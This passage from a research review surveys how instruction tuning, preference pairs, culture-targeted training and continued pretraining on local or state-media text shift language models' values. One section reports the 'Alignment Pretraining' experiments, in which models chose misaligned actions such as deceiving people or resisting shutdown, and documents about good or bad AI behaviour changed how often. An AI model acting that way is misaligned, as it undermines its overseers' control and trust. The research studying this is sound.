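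The largest model's punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question at all levelled off at around 60 examples. These are features of form, and Solaiman and Dennison did not run the same test for values, so the paper doesn't establish 60 examples as the minimum dose for shifting values. They also suggest that the number of examples needed should fall linearly as models grow exponentially. That is a guess from one size of dataset tried on eight models, since they didn't vary the number of examples for the smaller ones.

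### Ordinary instruction tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's values even when it isn't meant to. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, on popular datasets designed to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, supplied 255,751 English training examples. Alpaca supplied 46,801, which an earlier OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples. The 550 test questions are based on prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier project.

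Besides the size of each stance's drift, which they call drift magnitude, the researchers measured how early in training it came:

drift time = steps until the share is within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its peak (or low point) ÷ total steps

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and support for immigration by 15 points on the same questions.

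The drift time of 9 per cent corresponds to about 69,000 of the roughly 767,000 examples in three passes over WildChat, or about a quarter of the first pass. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at step 500, after 64,000 examples, and probably first saw the shift there. The shift may have been complete much earlier, so 69,000 is an upper limit.

That figure also includes all examples, and most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with immigration or abortion. If we assume that one in a hundred touched on the eleven test topics, the model had seen about 640 relevant conversations by then. A national project with a few thousand examples could then easily match that number.

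The direction of the drift matches what the datasets contain. Bhatia and colleagues picked out the training examples closest in meaning to the test questions and classified them in the same way as the models' answers. They found that 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. When they examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples more closely, 62 per cent were refusals of some kind and 38 per cent gave a balanced treatment of the issue.

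So the 38-point shift probably comes largely from GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides. A model that learns this tendency presents itself differently, but its opinions, if it had any, may not have changed. This is what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The Alpaca result is a little harder to explain this way, because support for immigration is a position. But Alpaca's answers are supportive on most topics, so the model may just have become more agreeable.

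Either way, the models took on the stances of whichever system wrote the answers. National instruction sets made from foreign data could also pass on foreign stances, even if every sentence is in the local language.

### Preference pairs

Many national projects follow instruction tuning with preference optimisation, where the number of examples is a poor predictor of how far values shift. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with 60,908 pairs each, and the stances set by instruction tuning mostly did not change.

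They tried three algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving far from its starting point. SimPO requires the chosen answer to be more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin, and has little further effect once the model reaches it. DPO works directly on the pairs, with the loss

−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)) ] )

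where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a setting, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The loss in this formula depends on the difference between the two answers. If both favour immigration and the chosen one is merely better written, making the model more favourable to immigration raises both terms by about the same amount and hardly changes the loss. Bhatia and colleagues measured the distance between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers in the standard datasets and found it very small for most pairs. The answers differed in length, tone and style.

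With UltraFeedback, the model's values mostly stayed the same, but not on every topic. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points under any of the algorithms, while SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. A model's values can therefore shift even when the answers it is trained on differ little in the values they express.

The researchers then deliberately made the gap large. They had a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as chosen in the other. This comes close to the control that PALMS lacked, because the two versions differ only in their labels.

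Under DPO, the smaller Llama model, already tuned on WildChat, changed as follows (in percentage points):

| Topic | Change in support when the chosen answers support | Change in opposition when the chosen answers oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +90 |
| Progressive economic policy | +77 | +63 |
| Immigration | +53 | +46 |
| Climate change action | +44 | +57 |
| Death penalty | +30 | +81 |
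| Racism | −7 | +15 |

These are large shifts for a dataset with about 860 prompts per topic. Opposition to immigration peaked 56 per cent of the way through training, after about 16,000 pairs across all topics, or 1.7 passes through the data. The same model could end up almost uniformly for or against abortion, depending on the labels.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves the model only part of the way towards the opposite one. The figures for immigration fit this conclusion, but those for abortion and the death penalty don't fit very well. Measured support for racism rose by 18 points even when the chosen answers opposed it, possibly because the judge, GPT-4o, sometimes scored sympathy with anti-racism as support for the topic.

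The size of the shift also depended on the starting model. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on the same pairs increased its opposition to immigration by only 16 points.

PPO and SimPO moved the Llama model much less. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, SimPO raised opposition by two points and PPO by eight. But in another set of runs in the paper's appendix, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 54 points. Drifts were also larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting point was weaker.

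For a country with its own preference data, this suggests that the contents of the pairs matter more than their number. The Polish project's 57,374 pairs are six times as many as Bhatia and colleagues needed to reverse a model's stance on abortion, but they would have a similar effect only if the rejected answers expressed different values from the chosen ones. An annotator who picks the more polite or more fluent of two answers supplies almost no information about values.

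Three passes over 60,908 ordinary preference pairs did not return the models to the stances they had before instruction tuning. This is a weak test of elasticity, because preference pairs aren't much like pretraining text.

### Tuning aimed at particular countries

In 2024 Li and colleagues introduced CultureLLM, which fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the World Values Survey, along with reworded versions of them. This trains the model more or less directly on a country's average opinion. Later researchers have looked for less direct methods.

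*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CultureSPA, in which a model produces its own training examples. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CLCA, which uses simulated conversations between people from the target country. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for answers that agree with a country's norms and compares this with CultureLLM's method on the same model.

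| Method | Training data | Model | Result on the World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM, in the tests by Zhao and colleagues | 500 examples for each of 9 countries | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Similarity 72.5 → 75.9 with one model per country, 79.5 with a joint model |
| CultureSPA | 62,127 examples for 18 countries | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alignment score 66.2 → 67.3 |
| CLCA | 69 to 143 conversations for each of 5 countries | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (best of seven models) | KL divergence 0.601 → 0.511 (lower is closer) |
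| CultureRL | 500 questions for each of 9 countries | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Similarity 72.5 → 79.5 with one model per country, 82.8 with a joint model |

The scores come from different formulas, so a one-point gain in CultureSPA can't be compared with a seven-point gain in CultureRL. All of these experiments start from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. A national project that starts from a base model, as the Polish one did, doesn't have to override a foreign developer's instruction tuning, so it might need less data.

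#### What naming the country does

In CultureSPA, Xu and colleagues took 260 survey questions and had Llama 3 write about 13,000 more like them. The model then answered each question once as itself and once as a person from each of 18 countries. If the answer for a country differed from the model's own, the question and the country's answer went into the training set.

Apart from the original survey questions, all of the training data comes from the model itself. Any gain must come from making better use of what the model already knows, so the method is a nearly pure case of persona selection.

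With no country in the prompt, the model's average alignment score was 62.29. Naming the country raised it to 66.22, and fine-tuning on 62,127 examples added only 1.07 points, bringing it to 67.29. A variant with 77,086 examples, in which the model first reasoned about how cultures relate to each other, reached 68.01. The basic version of the training lowered the score slightly for China, Germany, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Mistral 7B improved more, from 61.7 to 65.6.

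Adding data had little effect. With a fifth of the examples (about 12,400), the score was 65.52, lower than without fine-tuning. Using four times the full amount added 0.24 points. This would make sense if the training data contained only what the model already knew, since more self-generated questions would add no new information about Ethiopia.

Xu and colleagues also compared ways to choose the examples. Including questions where the model's own answer matched its national answer moved the model towards countries such as Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, and away from the Asian and African ones. Such shared answers made no difference in the persona calculation, but here they seem to have strengthened the model's foreign character.

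But CultureSPA names the country in both training and testing. The experiment therefore measures how well the model role-plays on request, and the model's default score could have stayed at 62.29.

#### What the conversations contain

Liu and colleagues used much less data and got a clearer effect, at least in one model. They had Llama 3.1 70B play two people from the same country in everyday situations, using names and places that fit the country. In one Chinese example, a security guard at a shopping mall directs an older tourist to the restroom and offers to walk him there. They then trained the smaller models on both sides of each conversation and on short explanations of what each speaker intended, such as showing courtesy to someone older.

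After filtering, 69 conversations remained for Japan and 143 for Britain. The average number and length of the turns imply about 28,000 and 76,000 words respectively, so the Japanese set is only slightly larger than the PALMS dataset. In the test, the models answered 44 survey questions, each time with the profile of a real respondent from the country. Llama 3.1 8B matched the respondent's answer 31.6 per cent of the time before training and 39.7 per cent after.

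The other models improved less, and Qwen2.5 7B, which had started closest to the surveys, got very slightly worse in English. The Llama model improved most for Germany and least for China, the opposite of what one would expect if foreign values were holding it back.

The study's controls are its most useful part. Training the same model on conversations about mathematics lowered the KL divergence from 0.601 to 0.582, about a fifth of the full improvement, although mathematics has no bearing on Japanese or Mexican values. Any study that only compares results before and after training may therefore be counting some improvement unrelated to its local data. PALMS used control models to try to account for this.

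Liu and colleagues also trained the model on 200 factual conversations drawn from Wikipedia articles about the five cultures. The divergence stayed at 0.601, and role-played conversations about dishes, festivals and music left it at 0.613. A model can apparently learn a lot about a country without answering surveys more like its people do. Instruction sets of this size that focus on national cuisine and public holidays may not shift a model's values at all.

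#### Rewards instead of examples

Zhao and colleagues selected 62 survey questions on which countries differ and turned each country's most common answer into a sentence stating a norm. They then had their model write several answers to each training question, rather than giving it answers to imitate. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer +1 if it supported the country's norms, −1 if it contradicted one, and 0 if it was evasive or irrelevant. Its scores matched human scores for 81 per cent of a sample of 101 answers.

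The training compares answers to the same question with each other. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

(r − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, none of them has an advantage and the model learns nothing about values from that question. Rewards of this kind can make a rare view common, but only if the model at least occasionally produces an answer that fits the local norm better than its other answers do.

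With a separate model for each country, the average similarity to the survey rose by about seven points, against 3.4 for CultureLLM's method with the same questions. Iraq gained most, from 70.8 to 86.4, and the United States gained only 2.4 points. The norms used for the rewards came from the same survey as the test, so some of the gain comes from training for that test. It is somewhat reassuring that on a different questionnaire, based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, the average distance from the countries' published scores fell by about half, from 246 to 120.

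The joint models are harder to interpret. A single model trained on all nine countries came closer to the surveys, on average, than nine models each trained on one. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that joint training leads to better alignment, but they don't specify in the main text whether the test questions name the country. If the questions do, the result again measures how well the model plays a part on request. If they don't, the joint model gives the same answers for Iraq as for the United States, and it can only get closer to all nine countries at once by spreading its answers more widely. Similarity scores of this type reward this spreading, as the example of random answers and Indian opinion on military rule showed.

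The separate models would be the closest these studies come to measuring a change in default values, if the questions didn't mention the country. One printed answer gives some reason for doubt. When asked whether work is the main part of life, the Turkish model began by explaining what people emphasise in the "Turkish cultural context", which is how someone would describe Turks to an outsider.

### Surveys and stories as training data

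If survey answers captured a country's values, a model trained on Korean answers should do better on Korean tasks than one trained on Greek answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for ten cultures in *From Surveys to Narratives*. They trained a separate adapter on CultureLLM's survey data for each culture, then tested every adapter on classifying posts from all ten as offensive or not.

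They summarise the results in a measure of distinctiveness. With M(i, j) as the score of the adapter for culture i on the posts of culture j, and n cultures,

distinctiveness = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ [ M(i, i) ÷ the best score of any adapter on culture i ]

A value of 1 means that every culture's own adapter works best for it. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B trained on survey data alone, the value was 0.76, and there was hardly any sign that an adapter did best on its own culture. Much of what the adapters had learned wasn't specific to a country. The survey may be part of the reason, since the training texts for many of the cultures were very similar in meaning.

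Survey training partly taught the models to follow instructions. The share of unusable answers from this model fell from 21 to 11 per cent after the training, and the researchers attribute much of the base model's improvement on the offensiveness task to better instruction-following. Whether survey tuning affects a model's behaviour at all is a separate question.

Adilazuarda and colleagues then supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles about the cultures and with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the norms that apply to them. In Llama, adding NormAd raised distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 and the score on the offensiveness task from 29.6 to 40.9. In Gemma and Qwen, distinctiveness rose by only 0.02, and the task score barely changed.

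Adding Wikipedia barely increased distinctiveness in Llama (0.78), much as it had not helped with values in the study by Liu and colleagues. With all three sources together, Llama returned to 0.76 and Gemma fell to 0.73, below its result with the survey alone. More local text made the adapters less distinct, so the total amount of text is again a poor guide to its effect.

The survey data also affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The Llama base model fell from 35.1 to 33.6. The researchers say the instruction-tuned version improved, but in their own figures it fell from 45.4 to 42.8. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised its score to 50.4, and combining all three sources raised it to 52.6.

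These figures probably don't measure factual knowledge alone. Gemma scored 8 after training on NormAd without the survey, and 65 after training on all three sources. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so a model that scores 8 must often be failing to give a readable answer. The fall in Llama's score after survey training could reflect lost knowledge, a change in how it answers, or both. Whatever the cause, a national project should test general knowledge before and after training, and read the model's answers as well as its scores.

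### The language of the data and its source

A dataset in Polish does not necessarily express Polish values. In 2024, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova examined this by fine-tuning multilingual models on texts such as the Bible and a collection of sentences for testing machine translation. Both exist in many languages with the same content, so researchers can change the language of the training data without changing its source. The models' values shifted, but according to Liu and colleagues' summary of the findings, training on such text often did not move a model towards a particular culture in a controlled way.

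This is roughly what one would expect if models learn values from the content of a text rather than its language. The Bible teaches the same things in Polish as in Korean. But changing the language can affect a model in other ways. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained the Brazilian adapter of the Llama base model on Portuguese instead of English versions of the same survey data, its MMLU score fell from 46 to 29.

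But local content in a foreign language can work. Liu and colleagues trained models only on English conversations, then asked them the survey questions in Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese. On average, the models' answers came closer to the survey answers in these languages too. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which had gained nothing in English, improved a little.

Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3 matched Chinese survey answers less well when asked in Chinese than in English, which they attributed to the model's weaker Chinese. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could therefore raise a model's score on a local-language survey by improving its command of the language, without changing its values.

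## Experiments with continued pretraining on local text

Opinions in plain text can carry over into a model's answers. The clearest evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, in which Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 pieces of Chinese text and saved a copy after every 6,400. After just 6,400 pieces of government-scripted news, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.

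### Chinese news in Llama 2

Waight and colleagues built three corpora of 41,517 documents each. The first contained scripted news, which Chinese newspapers published on a directive from the central government. The second contained other articles from the same state-controlled press, with similar topics, years and lengths. The third contained ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, a public collection of web text, excluding pages that shared much wording with state material. If all three had moved the model equally, the cause would have been Chinese text in general. A gap between the two news corpora suggests that the scripting itself mattered, although the researchers could match the articles only by broad topics such as business or local politics.

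The model trained for 1,000 updates, each on 64 pieces of text of up to 512 tokens. The full run therefore used at most 33 million tokens, with the first checkpoint after 3.3 million. Although the method was continued pretraining, the amount of data was closer to that of instruction tuning. The Polish instruction set has about 28 million tokens, while the Polish team's continued pretraining used more than 4,000 times as many tokens as the full run here.

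To make the models answer questions, the researchers instruction-tuned every checkpoint on the same 6,706 examples, mostly in English, and did the same to the original Llama 2. They then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and chose the one more favourable to China. This gives

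win rate = questions on which the further-trained model's answer is more favourable ÷ all questions

A win rate of 50 per cent means no overall movement in either direction.

With scripted news, the win rate rose steeply at first, reaching almost 80 per cent after 100 updates. That was a tenth of the training, so the rest could add little more than 20 points. The other state-controlled news and the ordinary web pages also made favourable answers more likely, but less so than the scripts. Small differences in win rate mean little, because with 144 questions the margin of error is about 6.5 points at a win rate of 80 per cent. Many of the questions also come from the same few templates, such as whether a given institution is corrupt or trustworthy.

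The win rate measures how often the answers moved in one direction, not how far they moved. If every answer became very slightly more favourable to the government, the win rate would be 100 per cent, even though a reader might notice no change. For the same reason, a win-rate curve that levels off doesn't prove that the model's opinions have stopped moving. The researchers partly dealt with this by also having GPT-4o judge whether each answer on its own reflected positively on China. The share of positive answers rose too, most of all with scripted news.

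Some individual answers changed a great deal. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on the full amount of web page data, the model still called China an autocratic state led by the Communist Party. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system in which party and government are separate. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

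The answers differed less on whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. Even the original model answered that they are, to a certain extent. The version trained on web pages dropped that qualification and wrongly added that China has a multi-party electoral system. Such an answer could count as a win, though it looks more like a mistake than a political position. As with the conversations about mathematics that brought a model closer to survey answers, some of the shift is unrelated to the content the researchers wanted to test. The difference between the results of training on scripted news and on web pages is therefore a better estimate of the scripts' effect than the 80 per cent figure.

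#### Why the model moved so easily

The researchers chose Llama 2 partly because it had seen very little Chinese in pretraining and probably almost no Chinese state media. There was little earlier Chinese text to pull its answers in another direction.

That can't be the whole explanation. If a thousandth of the model's roughly 2 trillion pretraining tokens were Chinese (an assumption), it had already been trained on 2 billion Chinese tokens, about 60 times the full dose. If all the Chinese text had equal weight, as the elasticity theorem assumes, the model would hardly have moved. Waight and colleagues point out that the last examples in training probably influence a model most, and in this experiment only the instruction tuning came after the news.

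The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. That model had presumably seen more Chinese, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on starting with a model that is unusually weak in the language. In all these runs they trained an adapter and left the original weights unchanged. A smaller adapter gave much the same results, but they didn't try training the whole model.

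### How far the shift carries across languages

Waight and colleagues also asked the questions about China in seven other languages. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese had the largest effects in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and a smaller one in Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese and Korean the fewest. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones. This matches the prediction from compression that continued pretraining shifts a model more in the local language than in English. The shift only partly meets the requirement that a rewritten value hold across languages.

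If opinions spread through shared tokens, training on a European language such as Polish should affect English answers more than training on Chinese did. Polish and English both use the Latin alphabet, and tokenizers cut Polish words into short fragments, many of which also occur in English. But a fragment of two or three letters carries very little meaning, so sharing it may not help opinions spread.

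Commercial models that nobody has adapted to China also favour the country more in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other countries, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the country in question 52.8 per cent of the time, which is about what chance would give. A difference between languages found after continued pretraining may therefore have existed before it.

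When the researchers translated their 6,706 instruction-tuning examples into Chinese and changed nothing else, all three corpora had weaker effects on Chinese answers. National projects usually tune their models in the local language, so the main experiment probably overstates how much of a shift would remain in their models. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that the translated examples show the model how a foreign assistant would talk in Chinese, since they come from a filtered version of Alpaca.

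The persona account explains less well why the model's answers about five other countries, including Russia and the United States, changed much less than its answers about China. If training had selected the character of a Chinese state journalist, those answers would probably have changed noticeably too. The model may just have learned what to write about China. The questions also didn't cover family, religion or most other subjects of value surveys, so a model could change this much on politics and still give its default answers on those subjects.

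### Partisan text in smaller models

An earlier experiment measured the size of the shift, which the win rate does not show. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three corpora came from news outlets and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source.

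The researchers used the political compass test, which places a respondent on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10, based on their agreement with 62 statements. RoBERTa predicts missing words and can't hold a conversation, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. The one large shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal).

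These results look much weaker than those from the Chinese news, but the two experiments may have found a similar effect. A model that moved by 0.64 points on a 20-point scale, always in the expected direction, would have a small average shift and a very high win rate. The answers about autocracy show that plain text can also reverse a position, so the size of the shift probably varies a lot between questions.

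Feng and colleagues also tested whether more training would shift RoBERTa's political leaning further. They suspected that the shifts were small because the models had seen too little text or trained on it too briefly, so they enlarged the corpora and added passes. The economic score stayed near the centre, and the social score changed somewhat but didn't approach either end of the scale. This suggests that repeating the same text may not do much to strengthen a weak shift, though results from such a small and old model may not carry over to current ones.

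The partisan text affected how well the models detected hate speech, as well as how they answered a questionnaire. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions for this task, each on the same tens of thousands of labelled examples. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored 89.8 and 89.9, and the two right-leaning ones 88.0 and 88.8. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning versions did slightly better. The differences are only a point or two, but they remained after extensive identical training.

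In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), researchers trained Alibaba's conversational model Qwen3-8B on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, and measured how often it adopted a user's position in a debate. After training on Wikipedia, the model did so 13.1 percentage points more often for left-leaning users than for right-leaning ones. After training on Grokipedia, it did so 1.2 points less often for left-leaning users. Because the two corpora had matching political content, the 14.4-point gap between the two versions probably comes from how each encyclopedia presents that content. The gap doesn't show how far either version had moved from the original model.

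### Whether the effect survives post-training

Post-training on 6,706 instruction examples is very light compared with what a released model receives. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the influence of plain text lasts through much more post-training. The experiment concerns the conduct of AI systems, such as whether an AI deceives people or resists being shut down, not national values, but it shows how durable the effect of a small share of documents can be.

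The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained only on ordinary text. For another, they added documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face a tempting choice and behave well. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In the test, each model read a scenario and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

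The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the added documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The documents had covered situations similar to those in the test, so the researchers also tested both models on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. The rate on those fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had evidently learned something more general than the right answers to particular questions.

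Roughly the same amount of text about badly behaved AI had much less effect. It raised the misaligned share from 45 to 51 per cent on the covered scenarios and left it at 40 per cent on the others.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. The conversations outnumbered the examples in the Polish instruction set by about 37 to 1. When the models were first instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

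This may be partly because the post-training included little about what the test measured. Tice and colleagues note that its safety examples mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, however, training on ordinary chatbot conversations shifted a model's stance on immigration, so post-training on foreign answers could undo a local shift in national values more easily than it undid this one.

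The researchers also did not train their models to reason at length, though many developers now do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence from similar experiments as mixed. The effects of added documents persisted through reinforcement learning in one experiment, but in another they tended to disappear when the model was learning to reason.

#### Adding the documents late

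A country that starts from a foreign model can't choose the original pretraining data, so it matters whether documents still work when added at the end of training. Tice and colleagues compared three schedules. The first spread about 5.5 billion tokens of documents over all of training. The other two each used only about 500 million tokens; one mixed them into midtraining and the other added them afterward. For the last schedule, they trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half new documents and half replayed training data.

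Before post-training, documents had a larger effect the later they appeared in training. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. The model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, and the one trained on them only at the very end did so 15.2 per cent of the time. Adding them late achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the documents, but the average score on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, from 49 to 47 per cent.

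Timing mattered more for the documents about badly behaved AI. When these appeared throughout training, the post-trained model behaved slightly better than the ordinary one, but when they appeared late, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

If the persona account is right, this result may not carry over to national models. These documents described how AI assistants behave, which is what the test measured. Training on 500 million tokens of Polish fiction might change a model's default answers much less.

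A national project could still write documents about an assistant with local views. This experiment used 500 million tokens, about as many as the Polish team used for midtraining, so that amount would be feasible. Some people would probably object to such documents as propaganda, and a ministry would have to decide whose views counted as local.

### Political stances in the original training data

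Local text competes with stances the model learned from the foreign developer's data before the adaptation and, if the project borrows that developer's instruction data, with stances it learns afterwards. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled six English datasets that developers had used to train three families of open models. On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents leaned left or right. If national text is similar, and political documents are about as long as others, 100 billion tokens would include about 5 billion from documents that lean left or right.

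The post-training data contained less political content than the pretraining data but was more one-sided. The pretraining data had 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.28 in Olmo 3's instruction data and 4.46 in its preference data.

The researchers then compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before instruction tuning and 0.96 afterwards, which suggests that the stances come from pretraining.

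This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Eight issues are also very few for a correlation. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put American policy questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three families. It concluded instead that the models' partisan leaning comes mainly from post-training, which either introduces or strongly amplifies it.

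Both could be right if pretraining sets the direction of a stance and post-training determines its strength. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, Olmo 3's base model leaned in the same directions as its later versions, but more weakly. Some of that weakness may come from the measurement, because base models follow instructions poorly. The researchers in the American study had to exclude one model family because its base model's answers depended entirely on the order of the options.

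If this reading is correct, continued pretraining on local text could reverse a model's stance without making the new stance strong. The instruction data would then largely determine how firmly the finished model expresses it.

### State media in national web text

Text from a country's web is also a skewed sample of what its people think. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for long passages that also appear in two collections of state material: scripted news and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword.

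Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the rest, so a project that removed state media by web address would miss most of this material.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, did count state media pages by web address, in a different collection of web text. They found that state media supply 0.2 per cent of pages in Chinese, 1.0 per cent in Russian, 7.8 per cent in Belarusian and 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. The count includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, which account for all of the 7.7 per cent in Norwegian Nynorsk. In Belarusian, about 60 per cent of the state media pages come from outlets under government control. National corpora in languages with less web text may depend more on a few institutions.

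These shares can add up to large amounts. If 1.64 per cent of a 100-billion-token Chinese corpus were state material, the model would be trained on 1.6 billion tokens of it. That is 50 times the full dose in the Llama 2 experiment, although it would be mixed with about 60 times as much other text. Whether the amount or the share matters more is part of the question of thresholds in the training mix.

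There are signs that state media already influence models outside China. Waight and colleagues compared four commercial models' answers in English and in the national languages of 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country and its government than answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways. Still, a project in such a country may be starting with a base model whose answers in the local language don't simply reflect American values.

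### Compared with a national training run

In the experiments with Chinese news and with late documents about AI, researchers took an existing base model, trained it to predict the next token of new text, and then post-trained it. National projects do the same, but the amounts and contents are very different:

| | Chinese news in Llama 2 | Late documents about AI | National projects |
|---|---|---|---|
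| New text | At most 33 million tokens | About 500 million tokens | About 140 billion tokens in Poland |
| Content | One kind of text at a time: scripted news, other news or web pages | Documents written to teach the behaviour in the test | Mostly general text, with perhaps a few per cent on politics |
| Replay | None | About 500 million tokens | 90 billion of 200 billion tokens in SEA-LION v3.5, counting English and code |
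| Later post-training | 6,706 mostly English examples | 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs | 57,940 examples and 57,374 preference pairs in Poland |

The difference in size suggests a national run should have the larger effect, but most of the other differences suggest a smaller one. Scripted news pushes a model in one direction, whereas a national corpus contains text by people who disagree about abortion, the church and the government, so much of their influence may cancel out. The ordinary web pages in the Llama 2 experiment are the closest match to a national corpus, and their effect was weaker than that of the scripts. Replay probably reduces the effect further, especially in English, because the replayed English text contains the views the model started with.

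The Llama 2 curve can't predict what happens at a national scale, because it ends at 33 million tokens and a win rate can't rise above 100 per cent. A national project could extend it at little extra cost by saving checkpoints during continued pretraining, fine-tuning each one on the same small instruction dataset, and asking each the same value questions in the local language and in English. Repeating this with an equal amount of neutral text in the local language would show how much of any shift comes from the content.

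## Whether the amount of data has a threshold

A threshold could be the least data that produces a visible shift, the share of the training mix below which a model learns nothing, or the amount beyond which a shift no longer reverts. The best evidence is for a threshold in the share of the mix, and it comes from experiments that taught models facts. Models can also change character rather suddenly after a few thousand examples, but part of that suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Nobody seems to have found an amount at which a shift in values becomes permanent.

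### The share below which a model learns nothing

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 320,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained small models on the mixture from scratch. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences about where a person was born or worked. Since the people don't exist, a model could get these right only by learning the biographies or by guessing.

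In each run, a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text or less, it scored about 0.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Its score was 0.8 per cent when the share was 25 per cent, 7 per cent at 30, 28 per cent at 35 and 58 per cent at 45. A model about six times as large, with four times as many biographies to learn, stayed near zero up to a share of 30 per cent and reached 80 per cent at 40.

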